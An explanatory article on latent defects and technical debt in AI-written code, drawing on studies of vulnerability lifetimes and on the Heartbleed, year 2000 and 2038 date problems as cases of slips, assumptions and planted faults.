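# Latent defects and technical debt in long-lived AI-generated code

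## What are latent defects and technical debt, and what checks does code pass before release?

A latent defect is a fault in accepted software that has not yet caused a failure anybody noticed. Technical debt refers to design or coding choices that save effort now but make later changes harder. Both have long existed in human-written code. They now concern AI too because language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write a large part of new software, and companies often keep software running for far longer than it took to write.

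Most AI-written code is under three years old, so claims about its long-term condition rest partly on measurements of young code and partly on inference from older, human-written programs.

### Three kinds of latent defect

Suppose a company wants customers to be able to download old invoices from its website. At a programmer's request, a language model writes a function that takes an invoice number from the web address, finds that invoice in the database and sends it back. The function works, but it could still contain any of three kinds of latent defect, which differ in how they got there.

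The function never checks that the customer asking for an invoice is the one named on it, so anyone who changes a digit in the web address receives a stranger's invoice. This slip is a vulnerability, meaning a defect that an attacker can use.

An assumption here means something the code relies on that is true when the code is new and false later. The function might allow six digits for the invoice number, which is enough for a company that has issued 400,000 invoices. When the company reaches invoice number 1,000,000, the download fails. A tester who passed the code in its first year was right to do so, because six digits were enough at the time.

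A plant is a fault that somebody added on purpose. For example, a dishonest contributor could add a line that releases any invoice to anyone whose request contains a secret phrase. Programmers call this kind of hidden access a backdoor.

More care when writing the code would have prevented the slip. It would have done little about the six digits, because they became a problem only as the company changed, so someone has to review the code again as the company grows. Whoever planted the third defect is working against the people who check the code.

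The usual definition of a defect fits some of these cases better than others. Digital Seams' *Zero-defects code* reproduces a 1989 Microsoft memo, which defines a defect as work labelled "done" that does not conform to the requirements. By that definition, the six-digit function has no defect until the millionth invoice, and perhaps not even then if nobody wrote down how many invoices it should handle. Whether a defect is latent also depends on who has noticed it. A thief could collect invoices through the missing check for a year, and the defect would stay latent for the company all that time.

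Language models may be particularly prone to defects that come from false assumptions. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026), a review of 24 studies, notes practitioners' warnings that generated code can look plausible while containing incorrect assumptions. An assumption that was false from the start counts as a slip, because the step that would have tested it is missing. The review also describes the evidence on quality as fragmented, with improvements in some studies and risks in others.

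### Technical debt

The idea of technical debt comes from Ward Cunningham, a programmer who worked around 1990 on WyCASH+, a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities. The team grew it from a working prototype and rewrote the older parts many times. Cunningham explained the rewriting in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992) by comparing shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development as long as the team pays it back promptly with a rewrite. It becomes dangerous when the team doesn't, because "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt." Cunningham thought enough of this debt could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

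In a later video, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, Cunningham explained more exactly where the interest comes from. If the program did not match the team's current understanding of its financial objects, the team would keep stumbling over the mismatch and slow down. The original debt was therefore a gap between the code and what the team had learned since writing it. Later writers widened the term. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, applies it to shortcuts in general, whether or not they are in first-time code. The wider sense is the useful one for AI-written code, because the AI that took a shortcut may have learned nothing since.

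In the invoice example, the company already has code that lays out an invoice for printing. The clean solution is to move that code where both features can use it. The shortcut is to copy it, which saves 10 hours. Every later change to the layout, such as a new tax line or address, then has to go into both copies, which adds 1 hour. After *n* changes the net saving is 10 − *n* hours, so the shortcut breaks even at the tenth change and has taken more time than it saved from the eleventh on. In general, a shortcut that saves *S* hours and adds *c* hours to each later change breaks even after *S*/*c* changes.

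That extra hour is the interest. The principal, a word Cunningham's 1992 report does not use, is the work needed to fix the shortcut. Suppose this is also 10 hours. A team that fixes the shortcut after three changes has spent 3 hours on interest and 10 on principal. Since the shortcut saved 10 hours, the team has spent a net 3 hours to have the feature sooner, which may well be worthwhile. If it waits until after twenty changes, the net is 20 hours. A team deciding whether to fix the shortcut today should ignore the interest it has already spent and compare the principal with the interest still to come. On these figures, the fix is worth doing if the team expects more than ten further changes.

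Interest on a bank loan falls due on fixed dates, whereas a shortcut in code causes extra work only when someone changes that code, which can be every day in a busy part of the program. *Technical Debt*, an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, warns that the metaphor often misleads people, because debt speeds up delivery only up to a certain point, which teams reach in weeks rather than months.

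AI could bring that point closer. *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (Reock, July 2026), a report from DX, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, found that the median number of pull requests per engineer per week rose 37% over four quarters, after adjusting for complexity. (A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can review before it joins the main code.) If changes to the invoice layout sped up by as much, a team that used to make one a week would reach the tenth in a little over seven weeks. This calculation uses an invented example, not data on real debt, and ignores the possibility that AI also shortens the extra hour.

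Technical debt is different from a defect, since a program can work correctly and still be hard to change. But debt makes defects more likely to persist. If the copied invoice code contains a defect and a programmer fixes only one copy, the defect remains in the other.

### From prompt to release

The programmer describes the invoice feature in a prompt, and the model writes the code, often with tests for it. Programmers increasingly give this work to a coding agent, a language model that plans, edits and runs code over many steps. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, sells one called Copilot. According to Plushcap's (2026) summary of GitHub's description, the agent takes on a task, reviews its own changes, scans them for vulnerabilities and for passwords and keys left in the code, and submits a pull request.

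Automated tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the output with a result that somebody specified in advance. The invoice feature might have two tests, both of which pass. One checks that a customer who asks for her own invoice receives it, and the other checks that a customer who asks for an invoice number that does not exist sees an error message.

A static analyser checks code, without running it, for patterns that have caused trouble before, such as a visitor's input going straight into a database command. The invoice function handles its input correctly, so the analyser reports nothing.

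Then a colleague reads the changed lines and compares them with the purpose of the change and what he remembers about the rest of the system. He sees tidy code that does what the request described, and approves it.

The programmer merges the change into the main code, and the company deploys it, so customers' requests now run through it. The company then watches for trouble, often by tracking the change failure rate, which is the percentage of changes that degrade the service and need immediate repair. Reock gives an industry benchmark of 4% for this rate. The rate doesn't count latent defects, because nothing has visibly gone wrong, so a company could keep an excellent rate while its latent defects accumulate.

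Human review is under the most strain of these steps. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms, comparing those that had adopted AI tools with those that had not yet done so. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also found that large gains in writing code shrink by the time the code is released, which they attribute to human bottlenecks. Longer reviews with more revisions suggest that reviewers are still reading and objecting, but they don't show what reviewers miss.

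The missing ownership check can get through all of these steps because each one compares the code with something that somebody wrote down or remembers: the expected results in the tests, the analyser's catalogue, the request, or the reviewer's knowledge of the system. The rule that customers may see only their own invoices was so obvious that nobody wrote it down, and the reviewer did not think of it. The six-digit limit gets through because it is consistent with everything anyone knows on the day of release. The backdoor can get through because its author can pick a phrase that no test will contain and write the line so that it resembles ordinary code.

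Three checks in a row catch fewer defects than their individual catch rates suggest if they miss the same ones. Suppose each check catches 70% of defects and misses the rest at random. Then only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, get past all three. Now suppose that 10 defects in every 100 lie outside everything the checks compare the code with. All 10 get through, along with about 2.4 of the other 90, for a total of about 12. These numbers are made up, but checks generally do miss some of the same defects. Four out of five surviving defects in this example are ones that none of the checks could have caught. Running the same tests more often, or adding a second reviewer with the same knowledge, would catch very few of them.

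Code that works can still be insecure. In the tests behind Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models produced valid syntax nearly every time, but their average pass rate on security was 56%. Veracode sells security testing and so has an interest in the problem, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain.

### How much new code AI writes

The best current figure is 52.7%, from Reock's report for DX, which covers April to June 2026 and draws on more than 500 organisations. In the same series, the figure was 24% in the last quarter of 2025 and 34% in the first quarter of 2026.

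These figures are less precise than the decimal place suggests. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), a newsletter with preliminary results for the same quarter, explains that developers estimate the share themselves, counting code that AI generated and people did not heavily rewrite. DX interprets the answers as the share of coding work that developers hand to AI, not as a count of lines. It expects errors in both directions, since developers may overlook code from fully automatic workflows or exaggerate because their employers like to see AI in use. All the organisations use DX's own platform. The newsletter puts the first quarter of 2026 at 27.4%, while the later report gives 34%, so the rate of increase is less certain than its direction.

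JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers a similar question between May and July 2026 for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). It got a similar result, 47%, according to Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026). Individual companies can be far above the average. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The share across the whole industry remains unmeasured, according to the same article.

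Counts of pull requests don't rely on self-reporting, but they have other problems. More than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which takes the numbers from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026). A pull request can hold one line or several thousand, so these figures can't directly check the 52.7%. The share looks much smaller in critical open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026), which covers a million code collections, reports that an agent was a named co-author on 10% of pull requests in May 2026, up from 2% in October 2025.

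That 10% is probably too low, perhaps by a lot. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that many agents work under the developer's own identity and leave no mark. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) instead judged authorship from the code itself, running a trained classifier over more than 80 million Python contributions, but its data stop around the end of 2024, before most of the growth. The most the evidence supports is an AI share of about half in mid-2026, at companies that measure it. The missing marks will matter more as the code gets older, because a company that finds a defect ten years from now will often have no record of whether a person or a model wrote the line.

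## How long do defects stay hidden in code written by people?

In large open-source projects, vulnerabilities typically stay in the code for years before somebody finds and fixes them. The best evidence on how long defects stay hidden concerns vulnerabilities because people keep unusually good records of them. A vulnerability disclosed in widely used software usually gets its own CVE record, which is a public, numbered entry. Open-source projects also publish their history as a series of commits, each recording one change to the code and its date. Researchers can link CVE records to commits to estimate when a vulnerability entered the code and when a programmer fixed it. The time in between is the vulnerability lifetime.

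For most of the time between a flaw's introduction and its fix, the public record contains no trace of it. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, timed only the last stretch, from the first public trace of a vulnerability to its fix, and found a median of 34 days. They left out fixes that came more than a year after publication, so the full median would be somewhat longer. Attackers sometimes know about a flaw before it is public. Research cited in *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, found that attacks on such flaws went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

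### Dating the mistake

A fix is easy to date, but programmers seldom record which earlier commit caused the flaw. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated when most of their 5,914 vulnerabilities were introduced. The vulnerabilities came from 11 projects written mainly in C and C++. For each fix, the researchers took the lines it removed, and certain lines next to those it added, and looked up when each had last changed. These dates often differ, so they averaged them, giving more weight to commits that were the last to change more of the lines.

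Suppose a fix in January 2024 replaces four lines. Three of them last changed in January 2018 and one in January 2022. The weighted average of those dates is January 2019, so the defect's estimated lifetime is five years.

The researchers tested this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins others had already traced. The true mean lifetime was 1,248 days, and the estimates were 117 days too long on average. Individual estimates were much less accurate, with a standard deviation of over 900 days, so they report only averages over at least 20 vulnerabilities.

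Across all the projects, the mean lifetime was 4.1 years and the median 3.0. Projects differed by a factor of four:

| Project | What it is | Mean lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | The code behind Google Chrome | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Firefox | A web browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux | The core of an operating system | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | An encryption library | 7.1 | 6.9 |
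| PHP | A programming language for websites | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Tcpdump | A tool for inspecting network traffic | 8.7 | 8.9 |

Across all projects, the lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the data. This pattern appears when people find the same fraction of the remaining flaws every year, however old those flaws are. Beyond 5,000 days, the curve predicts too many survivors, because no flaw can be older than its project. The curve also fits some projects badly, such as Tcpdump, whose median lifetime is above its mean. In an exponential distribution, the median is 69% of the mean.

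Alexopoulos and colleagues also compared vulnerability lifetimes with the age of ordinary code, meaning the average time since each line last changed. The two moved together, rising over the years in Chromium, Linux and the web server httpd and falling slightly in Firefox. Over the whole dataset, the mean lifetime of vulnerabilities fixed in a given year grew by about 43 days a year.

The researchers think lifetimes more likely grew because programmers kept adding vulnerabilities at a similar or higher rate while the code aged than because they added fewer and worked through a backlog of old ones. Clearing a backlog should have changed the shape of the distribution, with fewer young flaws among the fixes, but it stayed exponential and stretched. Vulnerable code was still younger on average than ordinary code, which the researchers take as a sign that searching for flaws does some good.

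A flaw can't be older than the code that contains it, so the flaw lifetimes researchers measure in AI-written code over the next few years will be short, whatever the code's quality.

### Why the averages differ

Two studies of many more projects found shorter lifetimes. Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues examined 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 projects for *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* and found a median lifetime of 511 days (1.4 years) and a mean of 948 days (2.6 years). Li and Paxson examined 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 projects for *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017). In half of the projects, the median lifetime was more than 438 days. A third of all the vulnerabilities lasted more than three years, and one in Kerberos, a system for verifying users' identities, lasted more than 21 years.

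Much of the gap comes from the date each study counts from. Iannone and colleagues counted from the last commit that contributed to the vulnerability. Li and Paxson wanted any error to be an underestimate, so they counted from the most recent change to any line that the fix altered or deleted. In the four-line example, both methods would count from January 2022 and give a lifetime of two years instead of five. When Alexopoulos and colleagues tried Li and Paxson's method on the vulnerabilities with known origins, its estimates were 347 days too short on average.

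In Iannone and colleagues' data, the measured lifetime of a vulnerability depends heavily on which commit is counted as its start. More than one commit contributed to the vulnerability in 61% of cases, and the first and last of these were 1,520 days apart on average. Measuring from the first commit instead of the last would raise the overall mean from 2.6 years to about 5.1. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because about a third of the links between commits and vulnerabilities that the researchers checked by hand were wrong.

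The samples also cover different software. The two larger ones include many small web applications, where some common flaws surface sooner. Li and Paxson found a median lifetime of 230 days for SQL injection, in which a visitor's input can run as a database command, and 781 days for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Alexopoulos and colleagues attribute such differences to the projects, because they found no significant difference in lifetime between types of flaw within Chromium, Firefox or Linux. Either way, a figure from OpenSSL is a poor guide to how long flaws stay hidden in a company's website. Li and Paxson also found almost no correlation between a flaw's severity and its lifetime, so more dangerous flaws do not seem to surface sooner.

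Published figures for how long defects stay hidden range from under a year to over five years, even for Linux alone. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, a post on a venture capital firm's blog, Qu (2026) reported a mean lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7 for 125,183 bugs of all kinds. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) found a median of 5.4 years for 6,464 CVE records. However, they counted a flaw again for each supported version of Linux it affected, which gives extra weight to old flaws because they tend to be in more versions.

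### The flaws that nobody has found

All these studies include only flaws that somebody eventually found, and a better choice of starting date would not remove this bias. A vulnerability that entered the code in 2008 and is still undiscovered appears in none of them. Such flaws have already lasted longer than most, so the true averages are higher than the published ones, though nobody can say by how much.

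Statisticians call a duration right-censored when observation ends before the event has happened, so only its minimum length is known. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) applies the term to faults still in the code when the study period ended. The usual way to handle such durations is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which includes each case only while it is under observation. Suppose a team knows of ten flaws and fixes two within a year of their entering the code, so 80% survive the first year. Another four are only a year old, so they drop out of the calculation after the first year. The team fixes one of the remaining four in its second year, so 75% of those survive. The estimated share that survives two years is 75% of 80%, or 60%.

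The remedy can correct for slow repair because the team has a list of the flaws that are still unfixed. Nobody has a list of undiscovered flaws, so it cannot correct for those.

### What young code can reveal

If flaw lifetimes are exponentially distributed with a mean of four years, close to the figure from Alexopoulos and colleagues, most flaws in recent code are still hidden. The share still hidden after *t* years is exp(−*t*/4), which is 78% after one year, 29% after five and 8% after ten.

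In a batch of code that is 18 months old, people would have found about 31% of the flaws, and the other 69% would still be hidden, or right-censored. If this batch and a ten-year-old one each started with 100 flaws, people would now know of 31 in the younger batch and 92 in the older one. The younger code would look three times as safe, even though it started with just as many flaws. Its flaws would also seem short-lived, with the 31 known ones lasting about eight months on average, because none could have lasted longer than 18 months.

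Most AI-written code has had even less time for its flaws to be found. If a company wrote its code at a steady pace over those 18 months, the average line would be nine months old and only about 17% of the flaws would have been found. But DX estimates that the AI share of new code more than doubled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so much AI-written code is only months old.

Counts based on public records add a further delay. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,951 vulnerabilities that had left some trace on GitHub before their public record appeared. The median delay between the trace and the record was 35 days, and the mean was 219.

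*The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta, 2021) examines more than 4,000 defects in 19 projects of the Apache Software Foundation. In one project, a file looked free of defects in the seventh and eighth releases but already contained a defect that was discovered only after the eleventh. The researchers also trained 15 programs to predict which parts of the code were defective. They then removed the "no defect" labels from the newest release, which had mostly added noise, and the programs' recall, meaning the share of defective parts they caught, rose by about 30%.

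Right-censoring can also make programmers seem to be improving. Qu reports that the average lifetime of Linux bugs fell from 3.9 years for those introduced in 2014 to 0.8 years for those from 2022, but points out that the 2022 bugs are too recent to have had long lifetimes. Qu considers the share found within a year a fairer measure, and this rose from 31% to 69%. But that share also excludes bugs that nobody has found yet, so it would rise from about 23% to 38% even if the mean lifetime stayed at four years. The actual rise is larger, so some of the improvement is probably real.

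The four-year illustration assumes that people discover flaws at a constant rate, and that this rate is the same for AI-written code as for the older code behind the estimate. It also assumes that somebody eventually finds every flaw, although *SoK* treats it as an open question whether searching ever exhausts the supply. The result is sensitive to the rate. With Chromium's mean flaw lifetime, people would have found 51% of the flaws after 18 months, and with Linux's, 27%. The rate may also have risen, since AI systems have been finding vulnerabilities in real software since 2024.

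A constant discovery rate fits vulnerabilities better than ordinary bugs. The median bug lifetime in Qu's data is a third of the mean, which suggests that people find the easy bugs quickly while the hard ones remain for a very long time. One bug lasted 19 years, and reproducing it took about 20 minutes of repeatedly running a particular stress test. A low count of ordinary bugs in 18-month-old code is therefore weak evidence of quality, and a low count of vulnerabilities is even weaker evidence.

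To learn more from such counts, researchers would have to compare AI-written code with human-written code of the same age that people had used and searched for vulnerabilities about as much. Without that match, a high count is more informative than a low one. Under the four-year assumption, if 18-month-old code already had as many known vulnerabilities as a ten-year-old program of the same size, it would have started with nearly three times as many vulnerabilities as the older program did.

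## Why did Heartbleed, the year 2000 problem and planted backdoors go unnoticed?

Heartbleed went unnoticed because the people and tools checking the code did not look at what happens when a message's stated length is wrong. Programmers knew about the two-digit years behind the year 2000 problem but expected the programs to be out of use by 2000. Backdoors go unnoticed because the people who plant them try to get past the checks.

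These cases, all in code that people wrote, are among the best-documented examples of a slip, an assumption and a plant.

### Heartbleed: a missing check

OpenSSL is software that encrypts connections between computers, including those between browsers and websites. On 7 April 2014 its developers disclosed Heartbleed, a vulnerability that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could hold passwords and the secret keys protecting a site's traffic. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al.) estimated that 24–55% of popular websites with encrypted connections were vulnerable at first, including at least 44 of the 100 most popular sites.

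The faulty code handled heartbeats, which are short messages that one computer sends to another to check that it is still there. The sender includes some content, called the payload, and the other computer sends it back. A heartbeat request has one byte for the message type, two bytes for the payload's length, the payload, and at least 16 bytes of random padding.

Suppose a browser sends the 5-byte payload "hello". The whole message is 1 + 2 + 5 + 16 = 24 bytes. The server reads the stated length, copies 5 bytes from its memory, starting where the payload begins, and returns them.

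Suppose an attacker sends the same 24-byte message but with the payload length given as 1,000 bytes. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the size of the message. It copied 1,000 bytes, starting at the "h". The first 21 were the payload and padding, and the other 979 were whatever lay next in the server's memory. The two-byte length field can hold a value up to 65,535, so one request could return about 64 kilobytes.

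Henson's commit *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* repaired OpenSSL with a comparison. The server adds up 1 + 2 + the stated length + 16 and discards the message if the total is more than the number of bytes that arrived. The total for the honest message is 24, which matches, but the total for the attacker's is 1,019, so the server discards it. The commit makes this change twice because OpenSSL had two nearly identical functions for two versions of its encryption protocol, and both lacked the check.

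Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's core developers, added the heartbeat code on 31 December 2011, and it reached users in a release on 14 March 2012. The vulnerability lifetime was about 2.3 years, about a third of the 7.1-year average that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for OpenSSL. People therefore found one of the most notorious flaws in the library's history fairly quickly.

### Why the checks missed Heartbleed

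Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the code that caused Heartbleed, said he "missed validating a variable containing a length", according to the Los Angeles Times' *German engineer who created 'Heartbleed' bug says it was an accident* (2014). Henson reviewed the change and also missed the error.

Unlike the rule in the invoice example, the rule that this code broke had been written down. The heartbeat standard, Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams (2012), *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension*, requires the receiver to discard any message whose stated payload length is too large. Seggelmann is its first author, and it came out within two months of the code. A written rule evidently does little good unless somebody checks the code against it.

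Anyone could read OpenSSL's code, but few people were in a position to notice Heartbleed. The Register (2014) reported that perhaps only Seggelmann and Henson had studied the change that introduced it, in a code base of 429,699 lines. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time, according to *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014).

Wheeler thinks a more specific kind of review would probably have caught Heartbleed. Reviewers who had to confirm that the code validates every piece of data arriving from outside would have seen that it didn't check the length field. This kind of review takes little effort for each new change, but it doesn't help with a large body of code already in use.

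Most tests use correct input, because users complain when correct input gives the wrong result. Such tests would not have caught Heartbleed, because every correct heartbeat message states its true length. Testing OpenSSL with other programs that follow the standard would also have missed it, since those programs send true lengths too. A code coverage tool would not have helped either, because it only reports existing lines that no test has run. Heartbleed was caused by a missing length check, so the faulty code could still have scored 100%.

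Wheeler thinks tests with deliberately wrong input would have found the flaw at once. He points to a similar case at Apple, whose encryption code accepted certain invalid versions of the certificates that prove a website's identity. Tests checked that the software accepted valid certificates, but none checked that it rejected these invalid ones.

Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, does produce invalid input, but most fuzzers of the time detected a problem only if the program crashed. Reading too far in memory usually does not cause a crash, so a fuzzer could have triggered Heartbleed and received someone's password in reply without reporting an error.

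Static analysers missed Heartbleed even though they were looking for this type of error. Coverity, a widely used commercial tool, failed because the route from the incoming data to the faulty copy was too complicated to follow, its chief technology officer told Regehr (*A New Development for Coverity and Heartbleed*). In GrammaTech's *Finding Heartbleed with CodeSonar*, a developer describes running the company's rival analyser on OpenSSL as soon as the news broke and finding nothing, partly because the default settings favoured speed over thoroughness. Miller, Kupsch and colleagues (2016) also ran analysers on the vulnerable code without success (*Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis*).

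Wheeler found one exception, a free tool called CQual++. An anonymous user at a government laboratory reported that it flagged Heartbleed when commercial tools did not. The user also called it "a bit difficult to run and interpret", which may explain why nobody had used it to find the flaw earlier.

### What found Heartbleed

Two teams found Heartbleed independently, 12 days apart. Neel Mehta of Google discovered it on 21 March 2014 while reviewing OpenSSL's source code. The Finnish company Codenomicon found it on 2 April with a new fuzzer feature. Besides watching for crashes, the fuzzer now compared the size of each reply with the size of the request and checked suspiciously large replies for signs of leaked data.

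Mehta's discovery shows that a person could find the flaw by reading the code, even though Henson had read the same lines and approved them. Codenomicon's discovery shows that improving how the earlier fuzzers recognised failures would have helped more than improving their input.

Once people knew what to look for, they quickly adapted other tools to detect Heartbleed. Within days, Coverity had a prototype that flagged the faulty line. It treated any number whose bytes the program rearranged as untrusted, because programs often do this to numbers that arrive over a network. GrammaTech's analyser found the flaw after developers improved how it traced untrusted data through the program.

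These successes are weak evidence that the tools would have found Heartbleed unaided. As Regehr points out, an analyser could catch the bug by flagging every line in the program. Catching it without overwhelming programmers with false alarms is much harder.

A year later, Boeck ran a fairer test, described in *How Heartbleed could've been found* (2015). He tested the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL with a fuzzer and AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it reads memory it should not. He knew this version contained the flaw, but as far as he could, he avoided using what he knew about it. The fuzzer found Heartbleed in about six hours. A newer fuzzer needed only five minutes, according to Boeck's talk *Fix all the bugs*.

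Boeck's method combines a fuzzer with AddressSanitizer. AddressSanitizer was first released in 2012, the same year as the flawed version of OpenSSL, so it was available for most of the time that Heartbleed went unnoticed. The fuzzer was not ready, however. Boeck recalls that early versions were awkward to use and that he had failed to make one work with AddressSanitizer.

How long a flaw lasts thus depends on the tools developers have and use, as well as on the flaw itself. If the newer fuzzer had been available in 2011 and OpenSSL's developers had run it on each change, they would probably have caught Heartbleed before release. Lifetimes measured in older software could therefore overestimate how long flaws last in AI-written code where teams routinely run modern tools, at least for the types of flaw those tools detect.

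Heartbleed remained a danger after it was disclosed on 7 April. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of earlier attacks in network traffic recorded at four sites, although they could not rule out a few targeted attacks. Attempts to exploit the bug began less than a day after the announcement and eventually came from almost 700 sources. Nearly two months later, 3% of the popular encrypted websites were still vulnerable.

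Installing the Heartbleed fix also did not secure keys that attackers might already have stolen. Only 10% of the sites still vulnerable after 48 hours replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those reused the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection against a stolen key.

Even the program that Durumeric and colleagues wrote to find vulnerable servers had a latent defect. It marked each server as safe until a test proved otherwise, so a server whose test timed out stayed marked as safe. The researchers estimate that this gave the wrong result for 6.5% to 10.5% of servers. Here too, the programmers had overlooked a case, and the output looked normal.

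### The year 2000 problem: an assumption with an end date

Many 20th-century programs stored only the last two digits of a year and assumed the "19". This was reasonable at first. Memory for an IBM 7094, a large computer of the early 1960s, cost around $1 per byte, according to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Programmers entered data on punched cards that held only 80 characters each.

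Suppose a customer record contained five dates. Leaving the "19" out of each year would have saved 10 characters, an eighth of a punched card. For 1,000 such records held in memory, the saving would have been 10,000 bytes, worth about $10,000.

The Senate committee explains that programmers expected the two-digit year problem to solve itself as owners replaced their machines and software. Many of those programs stayed in use longer than anyone had planned, so the two-digit year was technical debt as well as an assumption.

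The fault appears when a program subtracts one year from another. From July 1998 to July 2005 is seven years, but a program with two-digit years calculates 05 − 98 = −93. If it ignores the minus sign, it gets 93, one of the wrong answers mentioned in *Y2K cost savings will prove expensive*, an article for health professionals. The program could then use either result in a further calculation, such as a patient's age or the interest on a loan.

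No test that used only dates from the 1970s would have revealed the year 2000 problem. Programs that worked with dates far in the future would have met it early, however. In 1970, a program that calculated the final payment on a new 30-year loan would already have had to handle the year 2000.

Unlike Heartbleed, the year 2000 problem was visible, and programmers knew about it long before 2000, but nobody knew every place where it occurred. The repair was simple in principle. Programmers had to find each two-digit year, make room for four digits and add "19" or "20". But The New York Review of Books called this a "huge and tedious undertaking", because date fields could be hidden in programs in so many obscure ways. It was even harder to work out which of roughly 50 billion microchips, in equipment such as medical devices and industrial controls, might fail.

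The US Congress held its first hearing on the year 2000 problem in April 1996, less than four years before the deadline. The cost estimates presented there were $30 billion for the federal government and up to $600 billion worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*.

Owners could not say in advance what fixing the year 2000 problem would cost, even though everybody understood the defect. The Senate committee listed ten large companies that had revised their estimates, all upward. AT&T's tripled, from $300 million to $900 million. But the federal government spent a little over $8 billion, about a quarter of the 1996 estimate, although the two figures may not cover the same work.

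### Was the money well spent?

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have disagreed ever since about why. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) "Crisis Averted". In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin concluded nearly the opposite, that most of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent worldwide was unproductive or misdirected.

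Few systems failed at New Year 2000, but this does not show whether the repairs worked or the danger was small to begin with, because few failures would be expected in either case.

A better test is to compare places that spent different amounts. Quiggin (2005) notes in the blog post *Mini Y2K on the way* that Australia's government spent $12 billion on preparations, while countries that did almost nothing were unaffected. He takes this as clear evidence that people had overstated the risk. This is the strongest argument on his side, but the comparison is imperfect. Countries that did little may have depended less on old, custom-built software. They could also use new versions of commercial programs after customers in other countries had paid for the repairs.

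Defenders of the Y2K spending have a weaker comparison. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that Stephen Horn, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on the subject, argued that private companies had also spent heavily and that their boards would not have let them waste hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies' spending shows that their boards believed in the danger, but the boards could all have been wrong, since they were reading the same warnings and hiring similar consultants.

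Whether it was worth making year 2000 repairs in advance probably depended on the type of system. Quiggin's later article, *Y2K*, describes a US report that judged the repairs a success but concluded that small businesses would have done better to wait and fix whatever failed. Waiting seems sensible for a shop with one computer but much less so for a bank, where a wrong date can spread through millions of accounts before anyone notices.

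Researchers could have gathered better evidence at the time by keeping unrepaired copies of a sample of programs, setting their clocks forward and counting the serious failures. Quiggin reports that almost nobody did serious peer-reviewed research on the year 2000 problem or on the alternatives. Companies that now pay to remove latent defects from AI-written code will also face the question of whether the work was worth the money, and they too will need a record of what the defects would have done.

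### Repairs that postponed the fault

Many teams chose a cheaper repair called windowing, which kept the two-digit years and added a rule for interpreting them. With a cut-off of 30, for example, the program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. The earlier subtraction then correctly becomes 2005 − 1998 = 7.

The program works until 2030, which it will read as 1930. From the start, it also misreads a birth year of 1925 as 2025. Windowing therefore replaced one assumption with a longer-lasting one. The new deadlines are also harder to plan for. *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, in The Canberra Times, quotes Australia's Treasury as observing that the timing of the year 2000 problem was known precisely, which gave firms time to plan. Windowed programs have no common deadline because each team chose its own cut-off, and a team may not have told its successors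 which date it chose.

A related fault has the same date in every affected system, 19 January 2038. Many systems record time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. If they store that number in 32 bits, with one bit for the sign, the highest value is 2,147,483,647, which the count reaches at 03:14:07 Universal Time on that day. A second later it typically wraps round to −2,147,483,648, which the program interprets as a date in December 1901.

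Storing the number in 64 bits removes the limit in practice, and most modern computers do this. The risk is in older databases, file formats and small devices that still have 32-bit fields. As with the 30-year loan, some programs will reach the limit early because they handle dates beyond it, such as the end of a 12-year contract signed in December 2026.

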